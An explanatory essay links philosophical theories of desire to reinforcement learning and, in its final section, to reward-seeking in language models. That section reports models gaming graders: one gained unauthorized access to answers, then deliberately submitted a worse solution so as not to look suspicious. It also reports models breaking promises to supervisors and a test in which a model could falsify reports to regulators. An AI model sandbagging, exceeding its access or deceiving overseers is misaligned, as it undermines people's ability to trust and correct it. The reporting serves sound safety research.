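People who use this method can also disagree. Morillo and Schroeder both concluded that the dopamine system is the common cause of desire's effects, but Morillo thought that its activity is pleasure, while Schroeder thought that its activity causes pleasure. Both views fit the fact that this activity coincides with pleasure, but Schroeder's has more support because some drugs produce pleasure without acting through the dopamine system.

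A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to a step in Schroeder's 2004 argument that treats everyday rewards, which people want and have usually earned, as the same thing as rewards in reinforcement learning. If they were the same, a theory of reinforcement would also be a theory of getting what one wants, and so of desire. The review argues that they differ because people ordinarily think rewards change behaviour through conscious expectation, while reinforcement needs no awareness. Schroeder could answer that people may be wrong about how rewards work, just as they were wrong about much of what they believed about water, but he would still need independent evidence that both uses of "reward" refer to the same thing.

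A review of the later book, *In Praise of Desire*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a different doubt. Arpaly and Schroeder point out that people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the dopamine system, lose their motivation to act. The reviewer replies that this shows only that desires need the dopamine system to produce action. Some desires might be located elsewhere, including those that come from judging what would be best. A similar problem arises within the dopamine system, because neurons that reach different parts of the striatum seem to carry different signals. If these signals turn out to be several kinds of thing, philosophers using this method might have to give up the word "desire" instead of defining it.

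### Five test cases

Philosophers also test theories of desire against imagined cases, such as Warren Quinn's Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. Most people would hesitate to say that he wants the radios on.

Pober's character Marge has never eaten frog legs and is disgusted by the thought of them. At a dinner party she tries one to avoid upsetting her host, loves it, and orders frog legs from then on. Did she want them before the first bite?

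The other cases are a creature that can learn but cannot move or feel, an addict who seeks a drug he no longer enjoys, and a person who wishes she had never been born.

| Is there a desire? | Action theory (Smith) | Reward theory (Arpaly and Schroeder) | Revised theory (Pober) | Pleasure theory (simple version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radioman, for radios to be on | Yes | No | No | No |
| Marge, for frog legs before she tries them | No | Yes | No | Yes |
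| A creature that learns but cannot move or feel | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| An addict, for a drug no longer enjoyed | Yes | Yes, but weaker than it looks | Yes, and strong | No |
| A wish never to have been born | No | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |

Radioman resembles an agent that learns only from action prediction errors, and so becomes more likely to repeat whatever it already does, whether or not it is rewarded. His case counts against the action theory but not, as Quinn describes him, against the reward theories. But Pober admits that the case might be a problem for the reward theories if Radioman's brain produced a reward signal when a radio came on, and he otherwise felt and acted as before.

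On the reward theory, Marge wanted frog legs all along, because eating one produced a positive learning signal. One could reply that she really wanted food that tastes like chicken and did not know that frog legs do. Pober accepts this as a possible answer but thinks it attributes the wrong desire to her. The simple pleasure theory also implies that she wanted frog legs, since she was disposed to enjoy them. Morillo's version implies that she did not, because she felt no pleasure until she took a bite.

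Pober pairs Marge with Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. If his reward system predicted a reward of 1 and he received 0, the prediction error is −1. The reward theory implies that he had not wanted a Milky Way since childhood. This is an odd conclusion, given that his mouth watered, and Pober's theory avoids it.

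The creature that cannot move is like the critic in an actor–critic program with the actor removed. It learns which events lead to reward but has no actions to choose. Galen Strawson imagined creatures that cannot act but can feel pleasure and displeasure, and argued that they would want the things that pleased them. His example seems convincing, but if the creature feels neither pleasure nor displeasure, it is harder to see why learning alone would count as wanting.

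A defender of the action theory can call the wish never to have been born a mere wish rather than a desire, or claim that a person with this wish would still be disposed to act if she believed it could help. The reward theory counts the wish as a desire if the person's representing herself as never having been born would contribute to a reward signal. Pober's theory has more difficulty, because value covers only future rewards. It can explain some desires about the past, since an unread newspaper can be a sign that one's team won yesterday, but nothing a person encounters could be a sign that she was never born.

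### Whether desire must come before reward

Pober's main argument is about timing. A desire causes a person to try to get something, so it must be active before the person gets it. The signal for received reward changes only when the reward arrives, which is too late to cause the action that obtained it, but the signal for expected reward rises as soon as a cue appears. Pober concludes that an occurrent desire, meaning one that is active at the moment, must be activity in the expected-reward stream.

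Arpaly and Schroeder could accept this, because their theory is about standing desires, which a person has even when asleep. Pober replies with a comparison that Schroeder's own account suggests. A standing desire is like a light bulb, and an occurrent desire is the same bulb switched on. So if occurrent desires are in the expected stream, standing desires must be there too.

The original theory's best answer is that a standing desire can produce an expectation without being part of it. In the cue and food example, the cue has a value of 0.9 only because food brings a reward of 1. If food stopped being rewarding, the cue's value would fall to 0 with further experience. So the arrangement that makes food rewarding explains why the agent acts, even if that arrangement was last active at the previous meal. Pober's argument then shows only that the desire acts through an intermediary. The drawback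 is that Homer's trip to buy the candy has to be the after-effect of a desire he no longer has.

The strength of desires also supports the original theory. A parent may be more disposed to help a child now than in a month, but does not seem to care less about the child's welfare a month from now. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 after one step of delay and 0.35 after ten. If the strength of the parent's desire were this value, it would nearly triple as the chance to help went from ten steps away to immediate, whereas if it were the reward, it would stay at 1. Pober could allow the occurrent desire to vary while the standing one stays constant, but he would then need a measure of the standing desire that does not depend on delay.

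Arpaly and Schroeder rejected predicted reward on the grounds that predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober answers with the philosopher Bence Nanay's distinction between what a mental state describes and how a person uses it. Someone can both believe and desire that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. The two states have the same content, which is true or false. If the morning is overcast, she should give up the belief, but if she had a machine that controlled the weather, she should use it to satisfy the desire.

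This shows that a desire can have the content of a prediction. But the TD rule corrects a value whenever the outcome differs from it, the way people correct beliefs. Homer's reward system lowers its estimate of the Milky Way instead of changing the candy to match the estimate. Pober could reply that value also guides action, so an agent both adjusts it to fit the world and uses it to change the world. Some philosophers accept states with both roles and call them "besires".

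Experiments on changing needs do not settle the dispute either. Salt-deprived rats approached the salt lever before they had tasted salt in that state. In Pober's description of the reward system, information about the body affects received reward but not expected reward, so the rats should still have expected salt to be bad. To explain their approach, he would have to let bodily need alter expected reward directly. He can more easily explain the thirsty rats that did not favour sugar water, by saying that they did not yet want it more than pellets. On the original theory, they wanted it as soon as they would have found it rewarding.

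### The addict's excuse

Arpaly and Schroeder compare two parents who leave their infants in a freezing car overnight, one to take cocaine and the other to watch a football match. Both have done something terrible, but most people would judge the cocaine user a little less harshly. This is awkward for a theory in which blame depends on a person's intrinsic desires, because the addict seems to want cocaine far more than he wants his children to be safe.

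Arpaly and Schroeder reply that addicts want drugs less than their behaviour suggests. They attribute part of the behaviour to habit and part to the expected stream, which repeated drug use causes to overestimate how rewarding the drug will be. That overestimate drives behaviour but isn't part of the desire. Suppose the drug brings a reward of 1 but the addict's reward system expects 3. Arpaly and Schroeder would judge him by the 1. On Pober's theory, the desire is the 3, so their excuse fails. Pober concludes only that any excuse must have another basis, not that addicts deserve full blame.

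A reviewer of Arpaly and Schroeder's book doubts their excuse for addicts for other reasons. Unlike addiction, habits such as tics are fairly easy to stop once noticed, and people do not excuse cruelty because it has become habitual. Cravings may simply be what strong desires are like when unsatisfied. The reviewer suggests that people blame the addict less because his desire overcame his self-control, whereas the football fan can hardly have tried to control himself.

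Noggle (2016), in *Addiction, Compulsion, and Persistent Temptation*, offers an excuse for addicts that does not depend on which part of the system is the desire. Addicts can resist for a while, for example when a police officer is nearby, so their urges are not simply irresistible. But urges to do something disastrous normally vanish without effort. A man about to light a match to look into a petrol tank loses the urge the moment he realizes what he is doing. In addiction, Noggle suggests, the urge can persist even when acting on it would be a disaster, and resisting becomes harder the longer the urge lasts. Among airline pilots and physicians with addictions who knew they would lose their jobs if they tested positive for drugs, 80 to 90% abstained.

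Noggle's explanation works whether the urge is a desire, as Pober thinks, or an extra force, as Arpaly and Schroeder think. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, similarly separate the desire from control over it, arguing that addicts cannot control their dopamine system but may still control how it affects what they do. Neither account makes blame depend on whether desire is identified with reward or predicted reward, which seems an advantage while the neuroscience is unsettled.

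### Reward and value together

Haas's theory includes both quantities. On her theory, to desire P is to "subpersonally attribute a subjective reward or expected value to P". "Subpersonally" means that a mechanism in the brain does this without the person having to make a judgment. A coffee drinker therefore wants both to drink the coffee and to grind the beans, and a rat can want to press the lever as well as to eat the pellet. Arpaly and Schroeder's definition covers only the drinking and the eating. They explain the other desires as products of an intrinsic desire and a belief about how to satisfy it.

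Her theory of desire goes with a broader claim that the mind constantly evaluates things as better or worse and uses the results to select what to do, notice and remember. Some evidence comes from binocular rivalry, in which an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, such as a face and a house, and the viewer sees them alternate instead of blending. Viewers tend to see a picture more if it has been paired with a reward, and less if paired with a punishment. People are also better at remembering to carry out a plan when they will be paid for it, and Parkinson's disease impairs this kind of memory.

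Haas does not claim that evaluation drives every mental process or that it comes before perception and thought. A single counterexample would refute the first claim, and she expects evolution to have left some abilities that have little to do with value. Her more modest claim would be in doubt if researchers found many cases in which the mind selects among alternatives without using value.

If Haas is right about perception, though, her definition of desire may be too broad. A viewer whose brain has attached value to a face sees it for longer, without necessarily wanting to see it. Desire seems to require something more, perhaps that the value can influence what she does or plans. Haas suggests that philosophers may eventually do better to replace "desire" with "reward" and "expected value". They could then say that Homer's expected value was high and his reward low, without disputing what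 he really wanted. But they would still have to decide which of the two matters when judging how much to blame an addict.

### What the desire is for

A desire is for something in particular, but a reward is only a number, and the same number could come from tea, applause or a warm bath. Even "Nora wants tea" leaves open whether she wants to have tea or to drink it, and whether she wants it soon or just some day. Many philosophers therefore describe desires in the form "Nora desires that p", where p is a full proposition, such as that Nora drinks a cup of tea soon.

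According to Schroeder, a desire gets its object from whatever the brain represents when it produces the reward signal. The abilities that let Nora believe she is drinking tea also let her desire to drink it. The size of the reward signal gives the strength of the desire. In a computer program with the reward function "+1 if there is food in the mouth", the object would be the condition "there is food in the mouth".

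An animal's brain has no such condition written out, and several descriptions usually fit the same reward. A rat's sugar pellet is sweet, contains calories and brings blood glucose closer to its set point. Experimenters can separate these properties by changing one at a time. Underfed mice are drawn to saccharin, which is sweet but has almost no calories, and this suggests that sweetness is at least part of what they want.

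In his 2004 book, Schroeder instead treated the desire for food as merely instrumental, serving an unconscious intrinsic desire to keep the body near its set points. This view is close to Keramati and Gutkin's definition of reward as a fall in drive. The book's reviewer objected that a hungry child who reaches for a bread roll surely wants the roll for its own sake, not as a means to a stable blood sugar level. The objection seems right, because what a mechanism evolved to do can differ from what the animal wants.

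Carruthers denies that desires are attitudes toward propositions. He holds that they always include some degree of pleasure or displeasure, which varies continuously, like brightness, and cannot be put into a sentence. This view makes it easier to attribute desires to animals that cannot grasp propositions. But an owl that wants a vole presumably wants to eat it soon, so the owl's brain must still represent an outcome in some detail.

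Pober's theory requires a monkey that wants juice to have a link in its brain between the light and the juice, but a stored TD value links the light only to a number. The monkey would also need a model of what follows the light, or a separate prediction for each type of reward. An agent that chose by a single set of stored values would have no desires in Pober's sense, even if it worked hard for food. It could still have desires in Arpaly and Schroeder's sense, as long as it could represent the food when it arrived.

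## What reward training makes artificial agents pursue

An animal receives rewards all its life, but an artificial agent usually receives them only during training. For a language model such as OpenAI's o3, a neural network that writes text, the rewards come from a grader, which may be a program that tests the model's code or another model that scores its answers. The scores determine how the training program changes the network's weights. Developers normally stop grading the model and changing its weights once they release it. The model can still work for hours toward a result, even though it receives no reward for reaching it.

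In one common training method, GRPO, the model answers the same question several times. The training program calculates each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose one of four answers is right and gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The advantage works much like the TD error in actor–critic learning, with the group's average in place of the critic's value. The network doesn't normally get the reward as an input.

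### Pursuing what went with the reward

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. Training had not favoured seeking the coin over running right, because both had earned the same reward.

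More varied training can correct such a mistake. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), an agent learned to find cheese that was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left at random. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. It went straight to the cheese only in the third phase. The reward stayed the same throughout, so an observer could not have worked out from the reward function alone what the agent was pursuing at each stage.

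"Pursuing reward" can also mean more than one thing. A reader's comment on *Physics of RL*, an essay about how training shapes an agent's goals, gives the example of a hypothetical health agent whose reward depends on a person's heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent might seize control of its reward signal, or it might force the person to exercise forever, which would maximize what the reward function measures. Or it might suggest sensible exercise, as its designers intended. The agent's behavior during training could look the same in all three cases if it had no chance to do the first two things.

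### Turner's argument

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents would not come to value reward chiefly for its own sake. Reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes an example in which a robot grabs trash whenever it detects some near the centre of its view. Each reward strengthens this response, but the robot doesn't need a notion of reward to carry it out. If the robot never tampers with its reward signal during training, it never gets a reward for tampering. A robot clever enough to foresee the effects of tampering might avoid it, because the false rewards could train it to stop caring about trash.

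The argument fits agents that cannot represent their own training. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the well-known example of a boat in a racing game that learned to spin in circles for points. The boat was reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. But it was not reward-seeking, because it did not reason about what would be rewarded. A model could also seek reward without hacking it. For example, it might notice that it could cheat on a test, work out that the grader would catch it, and solve the problem honestly for that reason.

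Language models have read about graders and training, so they can reason about both. Turner's argument shows that they don't have to, but leaves open whether some will. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of models that reason this way. A late training version of o3 was asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers to a task, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

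Such examples show that reward-seeking occurs, but not how common it is. A model's written reasoning often doesn't match what it does next, and the model can take account of a grader without mentioning one. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which the model never mentioned grading.

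### Giving a model false information about its grader

A model that seeks reward should behave differently if it learns that the grader rewards something else. Telling it so in the prompt is an unreliable test, because the model may not believe the prompt or may recognize that it is being tested. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, instead trained models on invented documents.

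The documents included fake news articles, style guides and company memos. Some described the grader as favouring one way of writing code, such as list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the language Python. Others described users as favouring the alternative, an explicit loop. A second copy of the model read documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

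grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't − rate when users want them and the grader doesn't

If comprehensions appear in 80% of programs in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The grader's preferences must conflict with the users' because, in early trials with only one source of preferences, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing, so writing comprehensions could have been an attempt to please users.

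The researchers applied this method to four versions of o3 from successive stages of one training run. They used three choices of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. This required 36 copies of each version, each trained on about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early version to the late one. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any documents about what people want.

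A test with higher stakes set honesty against finishing a job. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete the task. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as wanting opposite things. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
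|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewarded completion, so those documents did not make it much less honest. Reading that the grader rewarded honesty had a larger effect and made it keep its word. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

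To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please a known party. The method identified the right party in all three on short Python problems. On three other sets of tasks, however, the copy trained to please users still slightly favored the grader. They also tested a copy that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to reward-hack. Its gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

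The o3 results come from one training run without safety training, so they do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The trend was clear on short Python problems and the promise task, but mixed on two other sets of tasks. vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. Reward training can apparently make a model more sensitive to its grader, but doesn't always do so.

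The measure also does not show that a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake. The model might seek approval to avoid changes to its weights, as a person might please an employer to keep a job. Turner's claim was about what agents value for its own sake, so the o3 results do not refute it. But they are evidence against using it to predict that trained models will ignore reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that training could just as plausibly produce other motivations that are close to reward-seeking but carry different risks.

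### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training can make a trait more common even if the grader never looks for it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is:

change in the average trait = covariance of w and z ÷ average w

Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the relative weight that training gives the answer. Covariance measures how much z and w rise and fall together. Suppose a model produces five right answers and five wrong ones, and mentions the grader in four of the right ones and one of the wrong ones. If training doubles the weight of right answers, the covariance is 0.15 and the average weight is 1.5. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives 0.1, so the share of answers that mention the grader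 rises from 50% to 60%. This happens whether thinking about the grader helped the model succeed or merely accompanied success. Soubki and colleagues found that such estimates closely matched the changes they measured in language models trained with GRPO.

How fast a behaviour spreads also depends on how common it already is. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equation for this. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share p of answers and earns g standard deviations more than the alternatives. Its advantage over the group's average is then g × (1 − p), and that of the alternatives is −g × p. Each side gains or loses weight in proportion to its share times its advantage, so one gains as much as the other loses:

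change in log-odds per batch ≈ 2 × k × g × p × (1 − p)

The log-odds is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), and k depends on the training method. For the same g, the log-odds of a behaviour found in half of all answers rises about 25 times as fast as that of one found in 1% of answers, because p × (1 − p) is 0.25 for the first and about 0.01 for the second. A useful but rare habit of reasoning about the grader could therefore stay rare for a long time.

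Varied training may help a habit of seeking reward catch up. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

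Suppose developers can run 1,000 rounds of training. If they run them all in one environment, a trick that works only there gets 1,000 rounds of practice, and so does the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. If they spread the rounds evenly over 100 environments, each local trick gets only 10. The general strategy gets the equivalent of 10 + 0.1 × 990 = 109 rounds in each environment if a tenth of its practice in the others carries over.

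*Physics of RL*, which predates the framework, reached a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at first, enough variety can make it dominate if it gives an average advantage and carries over between tasks at least as well as other skills. The essay describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic. For example, in the model, improving at a task without thinking about the grader does not improve performance when the agent does think about the grader. Readers also objected that the model ignores how hard a strategy is to learn, and that arithmetic carries over between tasks too without being reward-seeking. Variety may therefore favour general skills of every kind, including those that developers want.

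### Signals of value inside a language model

Some language models carry information that resembles value and TD errors. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for it in the list of numbers that a network passes from one layer to the next. They call each position in the list a neuron, though "unit" avoids confusion with brain cells.

To find value units, they trained a small second network, a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model's answer would be right. The probe learned by the TD rule, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When they removed the inputs it relied on least, the probe predicted about as well with less than 1% of the units as with all of them. Its predictions were only moderately accurate before the model had written anything, but they improved by the end of the answer.

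To estimate the TD errors, Xu and colleagues split answers into paragraphs and had the model complete each answer many times from every break. If 3 of 10 continuations are right when they start before a paragraph, and 8 of 10 are right when they start after it, the error for that paragraph without discounting is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A second probe found a similarly small set of units that tracked these errors. Xu and colleagues call these units dopamine neurons. In one example, such a unit's activity peaked when the model found a key step, and in another it dipped as the model made a logical mistake.

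They next disabled value units in a model with 7 billion weights by setting 1% of the units in a single layer to zero. The table shows the model's average accuracy on mathematics problems over four layers, tested one at a time:

| Units set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value units | 20.3% |
| Random units | 74.6% |
| Units that help predict the next piece of text | 76.4% |
| Units with the largest weights | 71.6% |
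| Units chosen by Wanda, a standard measure of importance | 65.8% |

In one layer, disabling the value units reduced accuracy to 1.2%. Disabling them in another layer lowered scores on three reasoning tests but barely changed them on two tests of factual recall. It also left the error units in later layers unable to track errors. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. The value units may simply be units with unusually large activity, so that disabling them would disrupt many calculations. Factual recall may also be less affected because it takes fewer steps.

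Even if the units do carry value, that would not show that the model desires a right answer. A spectator can judge a chess player's chances at every move without caring who wins. Theories that tie desire to expected reward require the estimate to help select what the agent does. Losing the ability to solve problems is also different from losing interest in solving them. A better test would be to raise the value signal for one of two equally good approaches and see whether the model chose it more often. Xu and colleagues did use the error units to choose between lines of reasoning, but an outside search procedure made the choice. Unlike dopamine neurons, which can make a rat learn about a cue when stimulated, the error units in a released model do not change its weights when they become active.

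### How trained models differ from animals

An animal's own choices keep changing what it learns. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes the "hot stove effect", in which someone who burns a hand on one stove avoids all stoves and so never finds out that most are cold. Early accidents like this can give two animals with the same drives lasting differences in what they pursue. Copies of a released model, by contrast, all have the same weights. Each can adapt to what it reads during a task, but it starts every task from the same state unless developers train it again.

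Animals also have several aims that conflict. A bee that visits flowers faster makes more mistakes, and no single balance between speed and accuracy is best for every purpose. Govoni and colleagues argue that animal behaviour cannot be reduced to a single objective, and that individuals differ partly in how they make such trade-offs. A language model's grader may also judge several things, such as whether code works and is readable, but training usually combines these judgments into one score before changing the model's weights. An animal's needs stay separate enough that thirst can raise the worth of water without changing that of salt. A defender of the reward hypothesis can represent this with a single reward that depends on the body's state, but a language model has no body for its reward to depend on.

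For the same reason, nothing satisfies a language model the way a meal satisfies a rat. Its thousandth right answer in training earns the same reward as its first, and no internal level rises toward a set point as it succeeds. Engineers can build agents with such levels. In 2006 George Konidaris and Andrew Barto designed a motivational system that gave a robot several drives, whose priorities could change during its life. In *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (2024), Naoto Yoshida and colleagues trained neural networks to control simulated bodies that had their own needs. They compared several definitions of reward and found that rewarding a fall in drive worked best. The trained agents changed their behaviour according to their internal state, and one learned to do so from camera-like images of its surroundings.

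Such an agent could still act on its needs after training ended. Its energy level is one of its inputs, so it could look for food when the level was low, even though eating no longer brought reward. In this respect, it is closer than a language model to a hungry rat. Unlike the rats in the salt experiment, it would probably not approach a cue for salt the first time it ran short of salt, because nothing in its training would have taught it to.
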